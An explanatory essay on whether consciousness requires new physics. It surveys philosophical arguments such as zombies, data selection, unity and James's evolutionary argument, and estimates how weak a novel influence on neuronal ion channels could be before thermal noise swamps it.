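# Does consciousness require new physics, and how would brains have found it?

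## What the claim says and the ideas it rests on

Consciousness, in this debate, means having experiences, such as seeing red, tasting coffee or feeling a toothache. Most brain scientists assume that experience depends on the ordinary activity of nerve cells, and that known physics and chemistry cover everything nerve cells do. A minority of physicists, philosophers and neuroscientists hold instead that consciousness depends on physical processes that are undiscovered, poorly understood or usually ignored. Their candidates include new laws of nature, the events in which quantum states turn into definite outcomes, and the electromagnetic field around active nerve cells. The best-known proposal comes from the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, who link consciousness to gravity-related quantum events inside nerve cells.

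### Experience and the hard problem

The usual definition of consciousness comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, used this definition to separate two kinds of problem. The "easy" problems are to explain abilities, such as telling one stimulus from another, reporting one's own mental states, paying attention and controlling behaviour. They may take a century or two to solve, but researchers know what a solution would look like, because explaining an ability only requires finding a mechanism that performs it. The "hard" problem is to explain why experience accompanies any of these abilities.

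When a person looks at a tomato and says "red", a complete account of the eye, the visual system and the muscles of speech would explain how the person tells red from green and produces the word. According to Chalmers, it would leave open why the person also has a sensation of red. He argues that asking why these abilities come with experience is not a conceptual mistake, unlike accepting that DNA stores and transmits hereditary information but still asking why it counts as a gene, which misunderstands the word "gene". Other philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, reply that once the abilities are explained, there is nothing else to explain.

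Chalmers does not think new physics helps with the hard problem. If quantum effects turned out to integrate information across the brain, one could still ask why that integration comes with experience, just as one can ask why the activity of neurons does. Besides this objection about explanation, there is a separate one about causes, which is that it is unclear how a brain could use the new process at all. Someone could solve the hard problem and still have no answer to the second objection.

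### Physicalism, causal closure and epiphenomenalism

Physicalism is the view that everything is physical, or at least that the physical facts determine all the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) borrows an illustration from the philosopher David Lewis. A picture made of dots may be symmetrical or cluttered, but these features are only patterns in the dots. Two pictures with the same dots in the same places cannot differ in their symmetry. Physicalists think experience depends on the physical facts in the same way.

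The standard challenge is the philosophical zombie, which *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism* (2026) describes as a being whose brain scans match ours exactly but who has no inner experience. Nobody thinks zombies exist, but philosophers dispute whether they are possible. If they are, the physical facts do not determine all the facts. Property dualists such as Chalmers conclude that people have experiential properties as well as physical ones, and that laws of nature link the two. On their view, the same brain could lack experience in a world with different linking laws.

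Causal closure is the narrower thesis that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Papineau (2005), in *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*, gives the example of an arm movement. The muscle fibres contract because of activity in the nerves, which is caused by activity in the motor cortex, and so on, without a gap that a non-physical mind would have to fill. Quantum randomness does not obviously open a gap either. Physics fixes the probabilities of random events, so a mind that influenced which outcomes occurred would have to change those probabilities, which would also violate closure.

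Papineau points out that the conservation of energy does not prove causal closure, though people often suppose it does. A special mental force could store and return energy as gravity does, and many of Newton's followers believed in such forces. Scientists stopped believing in them mainly because physiologists and molecular biologists kept explaining living things, including brains, without them.

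Whether new physics would refute closure depends on what "physical" means. If it means whatever current theory recognises, any new force in the brain refutes closure. But current theory will probably change, so Papineau prefers looser definitions, one of which is "neither essentially mental nor biological". Tegmark (2014) goes further in *Consciousness as a State of Matter*, arguing that if a soul pushed particles around, physicists could treat it as one more physical entity and work out its laws. A believer in new physics can therefore be a physicalist or a dualist, but in both cases the proposed process has to affect matter.

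Epiphenomenalism denies that experience makes any such difference. It holds that the brain produces experience, but experience has no effects. The biologist Thomas Huxley compared experience to a locomotive's steam whistle, which contributes nothing to the engine's work. On this view, one neural event causes both a sharp pain and the wince that the pain seems to cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) mentions an apparent example, in which someone who touches a hot stove pulls the hand away before feeling the pain. Pain is therefore not needed for the withdrawal, though it may still have other effects.

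Anyone who thinks that experience is something over and above known physics, and that known physics accounts for all behaviour, seems committed to epiphenomenalism, the view that experience has no physical effects. New physics offers a way to avoid this conclusion, because it lets experience, or the process behind it, affect the brain.

### Three meanings of "new physics"

The phrase covers three different things, and the problem of fitting a process into the brain changes with each.

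Some proposals require particles, forces or laws that nobody has found. These would lie outside the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity. Page (2020), in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings*, remarks that there is virtually no direct evidence on whether the Core Theory fully describes conscious beings. The physicist Adrian Kent, in the 1999 essay *Night Thoughts of a Quantum Physicist*, pictured consciousness and the brain as two coupled systems, each influencing the other under laws still to be discovered. Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, gives new laws of this kind a credence of only 0.2. The difficulty for such theories is that the unknown interaction must be strong enough to change what neurons do, yet have gone undetected in every experiment so far.

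Other proposals rely on an unsettled part of known physics, especially the collapse of quantum states. In Penrose's objective reduction, superpositions collapse by themselves at a rate set by gravity. Another proposal, associated with the physicists Eugene Wigner and Henry Stapp, is that consciousness causes collapse. Familiar forces already connect neurons to the particles inside them, so the doubts are about whether fragile quantum states last long enough in warm tissue and whether their collapse could affect a neuron in a useful way.

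A theory can also appeal to known physics that researchers do not usually consider relevant to the mind. The main example is the brain's electromagnetic field, which the geneticist Johnjoe McFadden and others take to be the seat of consciousness. The electric field around neurons is known to influence the firing of their neighbours without any synapse, an effect called ephaptic coupling. Researchers disagree about how strong this influence is and whether the field does anything that synapses do not already do.

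Some theories don't fit a single meaning of "new physics". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Approaches to Consciousness* (2004) sorts quantum theories by whether they use present-day quantum theory or need a future one, and it puts the theory of the physicist Friedrich Beck and the neuroscientist John Eccles in the present-day group. Beck and Eccles use standard quantum mechanics to describe how a synapse releases its chemical transmitter, but they add that mental intentions can influence the release. Standard quantum mechanics contains no such influence, so to that extent their theory also needs an undiscovered law.

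Panpsychism, the view that experience or something from which it is built is present in all matter, need not involve new physics in any of these senses. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes it from panprotopsychism, the view that particles have only precursors of experience, which give rise to experience when suitably organised. An electron could have either kind of property and still move exactly as standard physics predicts. Chalmers similarly expects his linking laws to supplement physics without interfering with it. Views like these need no new force on neurons, but their proponents still have to explain how experience could bear on what people say about it.

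### Superposition, collapse and decoherence

A quantum state can combine several alternatives at once. If a particle can pass through a left or a right slit in a barrier, its state is

ψ = a·(left) + b·(right)

where a and b are complex numbers. This is a superposition. A detector at the slits finds the particle on the left with probability |a|² and on the right with probability |b|², and the two add up to 1.

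The combination is more than a way of saying that nobody knows which slit the particle used. With no detector at the slits, the chance of the particle arriving at a given point on a screen behind them is

|a·L + b·R|² = |a·L|² + |b·R|² + interference term

where L and R stand for the waves reaching that point from each slit. The interference term can be positive or negative, and over many particles it produces a pattern of bright and dark stripes. A particle that had simply taken one slit or the other would give only the first two terms.

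Now let the particle disturb something nearby, such as an air molecule, differently depending on the slit. The joint state becomes

a·(left)(molecule disturbed one way) + b·(right)(molecule disturbed the other way)

The particle and the molecule are now entangled, meaning that neither has a complete quantum state of its own. The more distinguishable the two states of the surroundings are, the more the interference term shrinks. When they are fully distinguishable, measurements of the particle alone show no interference. This loss of observable interference is called decoherence. Large, warm objects decohere very fast because countless molecules and photons hit them.

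Decoherence leaves both alternatives in the equation, although they no longer interfere, whereas collapse leaves only one. Decoherence is a problem for any theory of consciousness that needs superpositions to persist in the brain, and it does not by itself produce the collapse that some of those theories identify with experience.

Physicists disagree about collapse because the basic equation of quantum theory, the Schrödinger equation, never produces it. Under this equation, a superposition spreads from the particle to the detector and then to the person reading it. Yet people always see one result, and this conflict is called the measurement problem. Defenders of the Copenhagen interpretation treat collapse as a rule for what happens on measurement. Many of them regard the quantum state as a tool for prediction, so that collapse is only an update of information. In the many-worlds interpretation,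 collapse never happens, and each outcome occurs in its own branch of reality. In Bohmian mechanics, particles always have definite positions. Spontaneous-collapse theories change the Schrödinger equation so that superpositions break down on their own, rarely for single particles and almost at once for large objects.

In 2025 the journal Nature asked researchers which interpretation of quantum mechanics they favoured, and more than 1,100 replied. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reports that 36% chose Copenhagen, 17% views on which the quantum state represents only knowledge, 15% many worlds, 7% Bohmian mechanics and 4% spontaneous collapse. Only 24% thought their favoured view was correct. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) breaks the answers down by career stage and reports a diversity of views in every generation.

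A theory that bases consciousness on collapse needs collapse to be a real physical event, a minority view that has become harder to defend. In 1999 Kent thought the central idea of spontaneous collapse had a fair chance of being right. By 2026 experiments had ruled out so many versions of the best-studied models that he called those models very likely incorrect, though he still expects a deeper theory to replace quantum mechanics.

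### How a neuron fires

Any process that affects behaviour must eventually affect the firing of neurons. The inside of a resting neuron is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the fluid outside. Molecular pumps and ion channels maintain this voltage. The pumps keep sodium ions out and potassium ions in, and the channels are proteins in the cell membrane that form pores for particular ions. Some channels open when a chemical binds to them and others when the voltage changes.

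Signals from other neurons raise or lower a neuron's voltage. If it rises to a threshold of roughly −55 millivolts, enough voltage-sensitive sodium channels open to make the rise self-reinforcing, because the sodium flowing in raises the voltage further and opens more channels. Within about a millisecond the inside of the neuron is positive. The sodium channels then shut, potassium flows out and the voltage falls back. This spike travels down the neuron's output fibre at full size, and if the voltage stays below threshold there is no spike. A weak influence can therefore decide whether a neuron fires only when the neuron is already close to threshold. Raising a cell body 20 micrometres across from rest to threshold takes a net movement of about a million ions' worth of charge.

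At the end of the fibre, the spike reaches a synapse, the junction with the next cell. In a chemical synapse, the spike triggers the release of a transmitter, which drifts across a narrow gap and opens channels in the next cell. In an electrical synapse, current passes directly from cell to cell.

All of this happens in warm water, where molecules constantly jostle one another. The typical energy of that jostling is Boltzmann's constant times the temperature, which is about 0.027 electronvolts at body temperature (310 kelvin). An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in moving across a voltage of one volt.

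This figure is a yardstick for anything that might act on a neuron. If a molecule can be in two states, such as open and closed, shifting their energy difference by E electronvolts multiplies the odds between them by e^(E/0.027). The voltage sensor of a sodium channel carries about 12 elementary charges, so a change of 15 millivolts shifts its energy by up to 0.18 electronvolts, enough to change the odds several hundredfold. A shift of a thousandth of 0.027 electronvolts would change the odds by only 0.1 per cent. An effect that small would be lost in the noise of a single channel, and could matter only if it pushed a great many channels the same way.

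### The objection in brief

Neurons and the proposed process must be able to affect each other (the coupling question). Natural selection must have been able to find this link and improve the brain's use of it (the selection question). What people say and believe about their own experience must depend on the process (the report question).

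## Why some people think known physics is not enough

Four arguments persuade people that known physics leaves consciousness out. One is about zombies and about what a person can learn only by having an experience. One is about how little of the brain's activity anyone is aware of, and one is about the unity of experience. The fourth comes from the psychologist William James and concerns evolution. Only James's argument requires physics that changes what neurons do. If the others succeed, a complete theory needs extra laws linking brain states to experiences, or a new view of what physics describes, but every neuron could still fire exactly as known physics predicts. (Penrose relies on a different argument, from Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal proof, which concerns mathematical understanding.)

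### Zombies and the knowledge argument

The physicist Sean Carroll, in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, sets out the zombie argument, which he does not accept, roughly like this:

1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. Whatever is conceivable is possible.
3. If zombies are possible, consciousness is not physical.
4. Therefore consciousness is not physical.

The third premise follows from the definition of physicalism, and most of the dispute is about the second. Someone who knows no chemistry can conceive of water that contains no hydrogen, but such water is impossible because water is H₂O.

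The knowledge argument is another argument for the same conclusion. In its best-known version, by the philosopher Frank Jackson, a scientist called Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. When she first sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what red looks like. If she does learn a new fact, then not all facts are physical. Many physicalists reply that she gains an ability, or a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew.

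In *Quanta and Qualia* (2016), Kent accepts both arguments. In his 1999 essay, he explained the gap by comparing consciousness with digestion. Nobody has a mathematical theory of digestion, but this worries nobody, because scientists know in principle how to turn any statement about digestion into one about chemicals in the gut. Nobody knows how to do the same for a statement about conscious experience, such as "I see a red giraffe".

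Carroll answers the zombie argument with a mirror image of it:

1. It is conceivable that consciousness is entirely physical.
2. Whatever is conceivable is possible.
3. If consciousness could be entirely physical, zombies are impossible.
4. Therefore zombies are impossible.

The third premise rests on the idea that if the right organisation of matter can amount to experience with nothing added, then anything organised that way has experience. A zombie is organised that way by definition. Carroll thinks people find zombies conceivable exactly when they find physicalist consciousness inconceivable, so he expects each argument to appeal only to people who already agree with it.

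The physicist Joe Henson (2012), in *Consciousness in Physics*, thinks Kent's demand for a translation of "I see a red giraffe" rests on a misunderstanding of language. He borrows an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which everyone has a box containing something they call a beetle, and nobody can look into anyone else's box. People could still use the word "beetle" with one another even if the boxes held different things, or nothing, so the contents have no part in what the word means. Henson thinks "pain" works the same way. People learn to use it from one another, and they are mistaken when they treat it as the name of a private object that physics has yet to describe. His argument is about how words get their meaning, and he does not deny that people feel pain. Someone who takes the hard problem seriously can accept his account of the word and still ask why the feeling occurs.

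Even if the zombie argument works, it cannot support a process that changes behaviour, because zombies behave exactly as people do. Carroll points out that a zombie world would contain a zombie Carroll who wrote the same article. Adding a new force to physics would not satisfy the argument either, because one could still conceive of a zombie with that force in its brain. The argument instead supports a linking law of the kind Chalmers proposes. Kent writes such a law as a rule that maps a system's physical state, S, to its state of consciousness, C(S), which is empty if the system has no experience. Anyone who knows the physics of S can predict what the system will do without knowing C(S).

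### The data selection argument

Someone reading a newspaper is aware of the words and perhaps of an uncomfortable chair, but not of the neurons that regulate breathing or of the ion channels in the visual cortex. Kent puts numbers on how much is missing. A brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons. If each fires about 100 times a second, the brain produces about 10¹³ signals a second. It also has about 10²⁶ atoms, so a classical description of their positions takes 3 × 10²⁶ numbers, three for each atom. (Kent prints 10⁷⁸, apparently a slip.)

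Conscious experience seems to contain far less information than the brain's signals could carry. When people decide whether a string of letters is a word, they process something like 100 bits a second, and not all of that consciously. Recognising one object out of about 100,000 kinds takes about a tenth of a second, or roughly 170 bits a second. If each neuron fires a hundred times a second, the brain produces tens of billions of signals for each bit that could be conscious. That rate is high for an average neuron, but even at one firing a second there would be hundreds of millions of signals per bit.

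Kent's argument can then be put in four steps:

1. Experience contains only a small part of the information in the brain's physical state.
2. Some rule must therefore determine which part.
3. The known laws of physics do not contain such a rule, and none follows from them.
4. So a complete theory of consciousness needs a further law.

Kent calls the missing rule a data selection principle. He admits that the first step is uncertain because nobody can calibrate introspection. Every neural firing, or even every moving atom, might slightly alter what a person feels, though he thinks this is very unlikely.

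The third step is easier to reject. Neuroscientists can hope to explain why some information reaches speech, memory and deliberate action while most does not, and the explanation will be about how neurons connect. Functionalists, who define a mental state by what it does, would say that this explanation already contains the selection rule. Kent regards such findings as raw data, like the observation that stones fall and that birds rise when they flap their wings, and he wants the simpler and more exact law underlying them. But there need be such a law only if experience is something beyond these functions, which the zombie argument was meant to establish. The numbers show how much a linking law would have to do, but they are not an independent reason to believe in one.

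Kent illustrates a selection rule with a toy theory that he does not mean to be taken seriously. In it, space is divided into cubes, perhaps not much larger than a neuron, each with an average density of matter. An elementary experience, or quale (plural qualia), occurs in a cube whenever the densities in nearby cubes over the recent past satisfy a certain mathematical condition. Different conditions correspond to different qualia. Experience depends on matter in this theory but does not affect it, which Kent accepts would make consciousness an epiphenomenon. The need for a selection rule therefore does not by itself require any change in how neurons behave.

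### The unity of experience

When someone watches a red ball roll across a table, the colour, shape and motion appear together as one ball in one scene, although different groups of neurons process them. The philosopher David Pearce, in *Non-Materialist Physicalism*, argues that neurons as biologists normally picture them could never produce this unity. His reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. At any moment, a person's experience is a single whole.
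2. On the usual picture, the neurons that contribute to it are separate objects.
3. Separate objects do not add up to one experience, however closely they interact or keep time.
4. So the usual picture is wrong, and the neurons behind an experience are not really separate.

To support the third premise, Pearce imagines many people each feeling a pinprick at the same moment. This does not create another mind that feels one enormous pain, and neither would better communication between the people. He thinks the same is true of neurons, which are separated by gaps of about 3.5 nanometres at electrical synapses and 20 to 40 nanometres at chemical ones.

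Pearce proposes that superpositions spanning many neurons give experience its unity, because a superposition is a single physical state and not a collection of parts. The mind would be a succession of these states, at a rate he puts anywhere from 10¹³ to more than 10²⁰ per second. He adds no new law. In his view, the Schrödinger equation always holds, so the wave function never collapses, and experience is the inner nature of what the equations describe. His proposal is "new physics" only in the sense that it relies on known physics that most people consider irrelevant to the mind.

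Many physicalists would reject the third premise. A brain can treat redness, roundness and motion as belonging to one ball by using them together when it guides a hand or produces a sentence. Perhaps their unity is nothing more than this joint use. Pearce cites patients who can see only one object at a time, and others who cannot see motion, to show how much binding matters. But these conditions follow damage to particular brain regions, as we would expect if ordinary neural processing did the binding.

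The physics is also a problem for Pearce, because a superposition combines alternative states of one system, whereas he needs to join several neurons that are all active at once. Entanglement is closer to what he needs, since it joins the states of separate objects. But neurons also become entangled with their surroundings, so something must stop the experience from spreading into the skull and the air. Pearce answers that decoherence breaks the larger whole into separate minds. He then has to explain why decoherence divides it at the boundaries of a person's experience and not between neurons.

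Other writers also look to quantum theory here. *Quantum panprotopsychism and the structure and subject-summing combination problem* (2024) is about how simple elements could combine into one experience.

The unity of experience may not need quantum theory, because a linking law could determine which experiences belong together. In Kent's toy theory, for example, two qualia belong to the same consciousness if a chain of other qualia connects them with no gap longer than a fixed number of cubes.

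### James's argument from evolution

If the linking laws leave physics unchanged, experience has no effects, and many people find that hard to believe. The 2024 paper on quantum panprotopsychism objects that this makes it hard to explain why people feel driven to reflect on their experiences. Carroll, who calls such views "passive mentalism", argues that crying at a funeral and proposing marriage are behaviour, and that something with no influence on either is not what anyone means by consciousness.

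In 1879, James's *Are We Automata?* turned this dissatisfaction into a biological argument against Huxley's theory that people are conscious automata, which James had himself defended in an unpublished draft. James noticed that pleasures generally go with what benefits the body and pains with what harms it. Suffocation, burns and hunger are unpleasant, while food, and rest after fatigue, are pleasant. Natural selection seems to explain this, because an animal that enjoyed suffocating would hold its head under water and die. But the explanation works only if feelings affect what animals do. If they had no effects, James saw no reason why burning should not give "a thrill of delight" and breathing cause agony.

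He knew of exceptions, such as the pleasure of getting drunk, but thought they involved experiences that were not vital or not universal. He also argued that a large brain is so unstable that its actions would be like throws of dice, and that consciousness loads the dice by strengthening some nerve processes and inhibiting others. At the end of the article he conceded that an unstable brain might act appropriately on average without this help.

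Kent's version makes the role of physics explicit. It starts from an assumption and tries to show that the assumption leads to something incredible:

1. Suppose that known physics, or some completed version that never mentions consciousness, determines everything brains and bodies do.
2. Then experience affects nothing, and natural selection cannot favour one way of linking experiences to brain states over another.
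3. Yet people's experiences are closely suited to their survival.
4. Hardly any of the simple linking laws one could imagine would produce such a match by chance.
5. So the supposition is probably false, and there are new dynamical laws through which experience affects matter.

The match in the third step involves more than pleasure and pain. A person running from a tiger is aware of the tiger. If experience had no effects, Kent says, the same person could escape just as nimbly while aware only of the number of certain particles in their kneecaps. People can also describe their experiences and feel that they have described them correctly. Brownstein (2025) builds on this last point in *On the Causal Efficacy of Qualia*, arguing that because written and spoken reports carry information about experience into the physical world, experience must influence quantum outcomes, and the standard rule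 for their probabilities needs changing. This argument assumes that the information was not already in the brain's physical state, but physicalists believe it was.

The second step of Kent's argument also assumes that experience is something more than the physics of the brain, which physicalists reject. If a pain is a brain process, it has whatever effects that process has, and it can make an animal withdraw its foot without any new law. The argument therefore works only for people who already accept the assumption, perhaps because of the zombie argument.

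For those people, it is the only one of the four arguments that requires neurons to behave differently from what known physics predicts. It does not require quantum theory, and Kent says it would have worked equally well in Newton's physics. A very slight influence might be enough if small advantages accumulated over the history of life. Kent put the chance that consciousness causes deviations from quantum theory at perhaps 15%, and the chance of detecting them within fifty years at about 3%. He has suggested experiments with conscious observers to look for them. In a later essay, he acknowledged the main evidence against them, that current physics describes living creatures very well and nobody has seen a dramatic anomaly. Any new effect would therefore have to be very subtle.

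### Swapping pain and pleasure

The new laws do not obviously explain what James wanted to explain. Suppose that experience does affect the brain, and that the relevant laws produce this sequence:

injury → brain state X → pain → withdrawal

Now imagine different laws, under which the sequence is:

injury → brain state X → pleasure → withdrawal

Animals would withdraw from injury under both sets of laws, although it would be painful under the first and enjoyable under the second. They would survive equally often and leave the same number of offspring, so natural selection would have the same effect in both cases.

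Kent raises this problem himself. He asks whether equations for an interaction between experience and matter would not "work equally well if we relabelled painful states as pleasurable and vice versa". His own example of such an equation shows why it is hard to escape. He supposes that the true probability of a pattern D of qualia, spread over all of space and time, is

P_true(D) = C · P_q(D) · A(D)

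where P_q(D) is the probability that quantum theory gives, A(D) is a weight that depends on the qualia, and C is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If A is slightly larger for patterns with more qualia, evolution could favour creatures that have more of them. If A is larger for pleasant qualia and smaller for painful ones, brains might come to produce pleasant qualia during useful activities. But nothing in the mathematics prevents A from favouring the painful ones, and then useful activities would hurt. Kent sees no reason why evolution would not work just as well that way.

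He has no solution, only the hope that the problem might look different once someone understands how experience and matter interact, and he acknowledges that it may be insoluble on any approach. In his later essay, he wrote that he was still struggling even to sketch a model that explains why consciousness seems so well adapted.

Henson makes a similar criticism from outside. He says that if physicists discovered a new process in the brain, they would have another physical phenomenon but still not know why some instances of it feel good and others bad.

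James's argument is persuasive because it takes for granted that pleasure attracts and pain repels. His suffocating animal stays under water because it enjoys being there. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) relies on the same assumption when it claims that swapping red and green would make no difference to behaviour, but swapping pleasure and pain would lead people to make fatal choices. That is true if the swapped feelings keep their usual effects, but behaviour stays the same if their effects are swapped too.

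### Psychophysical harmony

Philosophers call this the problem of "psychophysical harmony". In *Psychophysical Harmony*, Cutter and Crummett use the term for matches between experiences and behaviour, and among experiences themselves, that seem extremely lucky. For example, pain gives people a reason to avoid whatever causes it, and they do avoid it. People also say that red looks more like orange than like green, and it does look that way to them. If the linking laws gave everyone the same buzzing sensation whatever their brains were doing, people would still say this, but they would be wrong.

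Explaining by natural selection why injuries hurt assumes that pain goes with avoidance. Selection cannot explain that link, because it acts on animals and not on the laws of nature. Williams (2025), in *Qualia & Natural Selection*, uses the Price equation, a standard formula for how selection changes the average value of a trait, to work out when selection on physical structure would have consistent effects on felt qualities. Roughly, this requires that structure and quality determine each other closely enough. But laws with pain and pleasure swapped would meet that condition just as well as the actual laws.

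Cutter and Crummett argue that letting experience act on the brain does not help either. They imagine a machine that makes a loud noise just before it prints "LOUD" and a high note just before it prints "HIGH". Finding out that the sounds influence the printing would not explain why the words describe the sounds, because louder sounds might have made the words longer instead. Similarly, pain's influence on neurons could have pushed behaviour in any direction, and only a very special law would push it towards avoidance.

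They take harmony to be evidence for God because God would have a reason to choose such a law. In their example, someone who initially thinks atheism is ten times as probable as theism, and that harmony is fifty times as likely if God exists as if God doesn't, should conclude that theism is five times as probable as atheism. The numbers are invented, and the argument's strength depends on how strong the case is against other explanations of harmony.

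Functionalism offers one answer to the argument from psychophysical harmony. If pain is by definition the state that responds to damage and drives an animal away from its cause, then a state that did this could not be pleasure, and the supposed world where pain and pleasure are swapped is misdescribed. *A Comprehensive Critique of the Argument from Psychophysical Harmony* (Montesinos, Collier and Lawal, 2023) lists the boldest form of this answer, type-A physicalism, first among the views that avoid the problem. On this view, someone who knew all the physical facts and reasoned well enough could see that those facts rule out a different experience.

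Most physicalists today think instead that the identity of pain with a particular function has to be discovered. Cutter and Crummett accept that such an identity would explain harmony. They object that functionalism in general is only the claim that pain is some function or other. Nobody could have known before looking at the evidence that the function would be a fitting one, so functionalism predicts harmony no better than dualism does. This objection does not apply to type-A physicalism, which they set aside at the start. But type-A physicalists have to deny that zombies or swapped feelings are even coherently conceivable, and Kent finds that denial incoherent. Another difficulty is that if a mind with no body felt exactly what a torture victim feels, its experience would seem just as bad, although it would have no behaviour to make it so.

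The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch suggests a way to keep experience distinct from function and still explain why the two match. She argues that if pain has any power, it must be the power to make one try to get rid of it. Cutter and Crummett grant that this is plausible for pain's effects on other mental states, such as the decision to escape. They think it fails for physical effects, because a pain could, without contradiction, put out a candle on the other side of the world or move particles in the brain in a way that does nothing to help the sufferer escape.

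Bradford Saad proposes a law on which an experience causes whatever physical state is the most appropriate response to it, within certain limits. This would be unlike any other law in physics because it would refer to what is appropriate. It would explain why experience and behavior match, as when pain leads to avoidance. But Cutter and Crummett point out that a reversed law, on which each brain state produces the experience that best suits its role, may explain the match just as well. The reversed law gives experience no effect on neurons.

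## How would a brain detect and use the process?

If experience is to influence the brain, as James's argument requires, the influence needs a physical route. Suppose experience depends on some process outside ordinary neuroscience, and call it X. It could be an unknown force, a kind of collapse or an electromagnetic field. When someone sips coffee and says "that's bitter", X has to fit somewhere between the tongue and the voice. For X to do what its supporters want, all of this must happen:

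1. Signals from the tongue change the activity of neurons, and the neurons change the state of X.
2. X changes something in neurons, such as the chance that an ion channel opens.
3. The change grows, or adds up over many channels, until it stands out from random noise and affects which neurons fire.
4. The altered firing changes what the person does.
5. Because such changes in behaviour helped animals survive and reproduce, natural selection kept the link with X and improved it.
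6. What the person says and believes about the taste depends on the state of X.

The coupling question covers steps 1 to 4, the selection question step 5 and the report question step 6.

A theory can fail at any of these steps. If neurons don't affect X, then X carries no information about the coffee, and its influence on the brain is just noise. If X doesn't affect neurons, it is a by-product like Huxley's steam whistle. An influence that made neurons fire at random moments would change behaviour, but selection would tend to remove it. X could also be useful without explaining reports. For instance, it might steady a person's hand without affecting the words they choose to describe their feelings.

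Carroll asks anyone who proposes such a link to write it down as a law. If experience affects quantum outcomes, the probability of an outcome a no longer depends only on its coefficient in the quantum state, ψ_a. The rule becomes

p(a) = f(ψ_a, M_a)

where M_a stands for something mental. The proposer then has to specify what M_a is, how it changes over time and what the function f is. Few proposals get this far.

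Carroll also points out that if a brain state P always leads to a mental state M, and M always leads to behaviour B, one could write a law that goes straight from P to B. He concludes that M might as well have no effect. This seems too strong, because if the shortened law differs from the Core Theory, neurons do something that known physics does not predict, and an experiment could detect it. But the experiment would not show that M was an experience.

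### Early versions of the objection

This objection has no single standard source. Parts of it appear in reviews of Penrose's books, philosophical work on zombies and online debates.

*Is Quantum Mechanics Relevant To Understanding Consciousness?* (Klein, 1995), a review of Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind* by the vision scientist Stanley Klein, came close to the coupling question. Penrose wanted a single quantum state to extend over a large part of the brain, so it would have to cross the gaps between neurons. Klein complained that Penrose offered no mechanism for this beyond suggesting that evolution may have found one. Penrose also suggested that microtubules, which are protein filaments inside cells, adjust the strength of synapses. Klein found no example in the book of an adjustment that would require quantum effects rather than ordinary chemistry. Still, he thought that the role of the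 observer in quantum theory might help people understand subjective experience.

In *Does consciousness emerge from quantum processes?* (1996), the philosopher Patricia Churchland raised similar doubts. She asked whether the millivolt signals in a neuron's membrane would swamp any quantum effects in its microtubules, and how such effects would help to explain memory, hallucinations or attention. In her view, supporters could answer only that the signals might not swamp the effects, and that the effects might somehow help. She compared the theory's explanatory power to that of "pixie dust in the synapses". She and Rick Grush had already criticised the theory in a 1995 article, "Gaps in Penrose's Toilings". Penrose and Hameroff replied that the article's arguments were highly misleading and in some important respects factually wrong.

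Penrose argued that mathematicians see truths that no algorithm could reliably find, and he doubted that natural selection could have produced this ability in the usual way. Dennett (1989), in *Review of Penrose, The Emperor's New Mind*, answered with the example of chess. There is probably no practical algorithm that guarantees checkmate, yet chess programs are algorithms and win almost all the time. Selection could likewise have favoured brains that run good but fallible algorithms for staying alive, and those algorithms might also happen to be good at recognising mathematical truths. Dennett's argument does not rule out a quantum process in the brain, but it does mean that an impressive ability is not enough to show that selection needed one.

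### How strong must the influence be?

None of these writers put a number on how strong X would have to be. Ion channels make an estimate possible, because they turn small changes in voltage into electric currents and physiologists have measured them closely. Duran-Urriago and Marzen (2023), in *Not so optimal*, use the simplest model, in which a channel is either open or closed. The odds are

P(open) / P(closed) = e^(−ΔG/kT), with ΔG = ΔG₀ − qV

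Here ΔG is the energy of the open state minus that of the closed state, ΔG₀ is its value when the voltage V is zero, q is the charge that moves across the membrane when the channel opens, and kT is the typical thermal energy, 0.027 electronvolts.

*The 70‐year search for the voltage‐sensing mechanism of ion channels* (Catacuzzeno and Franciolini, 2022) reports that q is 12 to 14 elementary charges for a well-studied potassium channel. Researchers obtained this figure by measuring the total charge that moves when all the channels in a cell open and dividing by the number of channels.

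With 12 charges, a change of one millivolt shifts ΔG by 12 × 0.001 = 0.012 electronvolts. This multiplies the odds of opening by e^(0.012/0.027), or about 1.6. A channel that was open half the time would be open about 61% of the time.

Real channels are usually less responsive than the two-state model predicts, so the model tends to overestimate the effect X would have on them. A real channel has four voltage sensors, each of which moves about three charges, and all four must be in position before the channel opens. If the sensors move independently, a millivolt multiplies the odds that the channel is open by 1.6 only when the channel is almost always closed. For a channel that is open half the time, the factor is about 1.15.

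Now suppose that X shifts ΔG by a millionth of an electronvolt. A channel that was open 50% of the time would be open 50.0009% of the time. To tell the difference, something in the brain would have to combine many readings of whether channels are open. With N independent readings, the open fraction varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1/(2√N). A small energy shift E changes the fraction by E/(4kT). The two are equal when

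N = (2kT/E)²

N, the number of readings, is about 20 for a shift of 0.012 electronvolts and roughly 3 billion for a shift of a millionth of an electronvolt. In both cases, N readings put the signal only one standard deviation above chance, and chance alone produces a rise that large about one time in six. For the smaller shift, reaching three standard deviations would take about 26 billion readings.

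The channels in one part of a cell do not give independent readings, because they all respond to the same fluctuating voltage. If they did, a neuron with a million channels, each giving a reading every millisecond, could collect three billion readings in about three seconds. X's push is equivalent to a change of only 0.08 microvolts. *A consensus layer V pyramidal neuron can sustain interpulse-interval coding* puts the thermal noise in a cortical neuron's voltage at 4.2 microvolts, about fifty times as much, and treats this as the least troublesome source of noise. The random opening and closing of sodium channels causes much larger fluctuations. Adding channels to the same cell does not average out noise in the voltage they share. It would take about 2,500 cells, or 2,500 separate moments in one cell, to reduce the thermal noise alone to the size of the signal.

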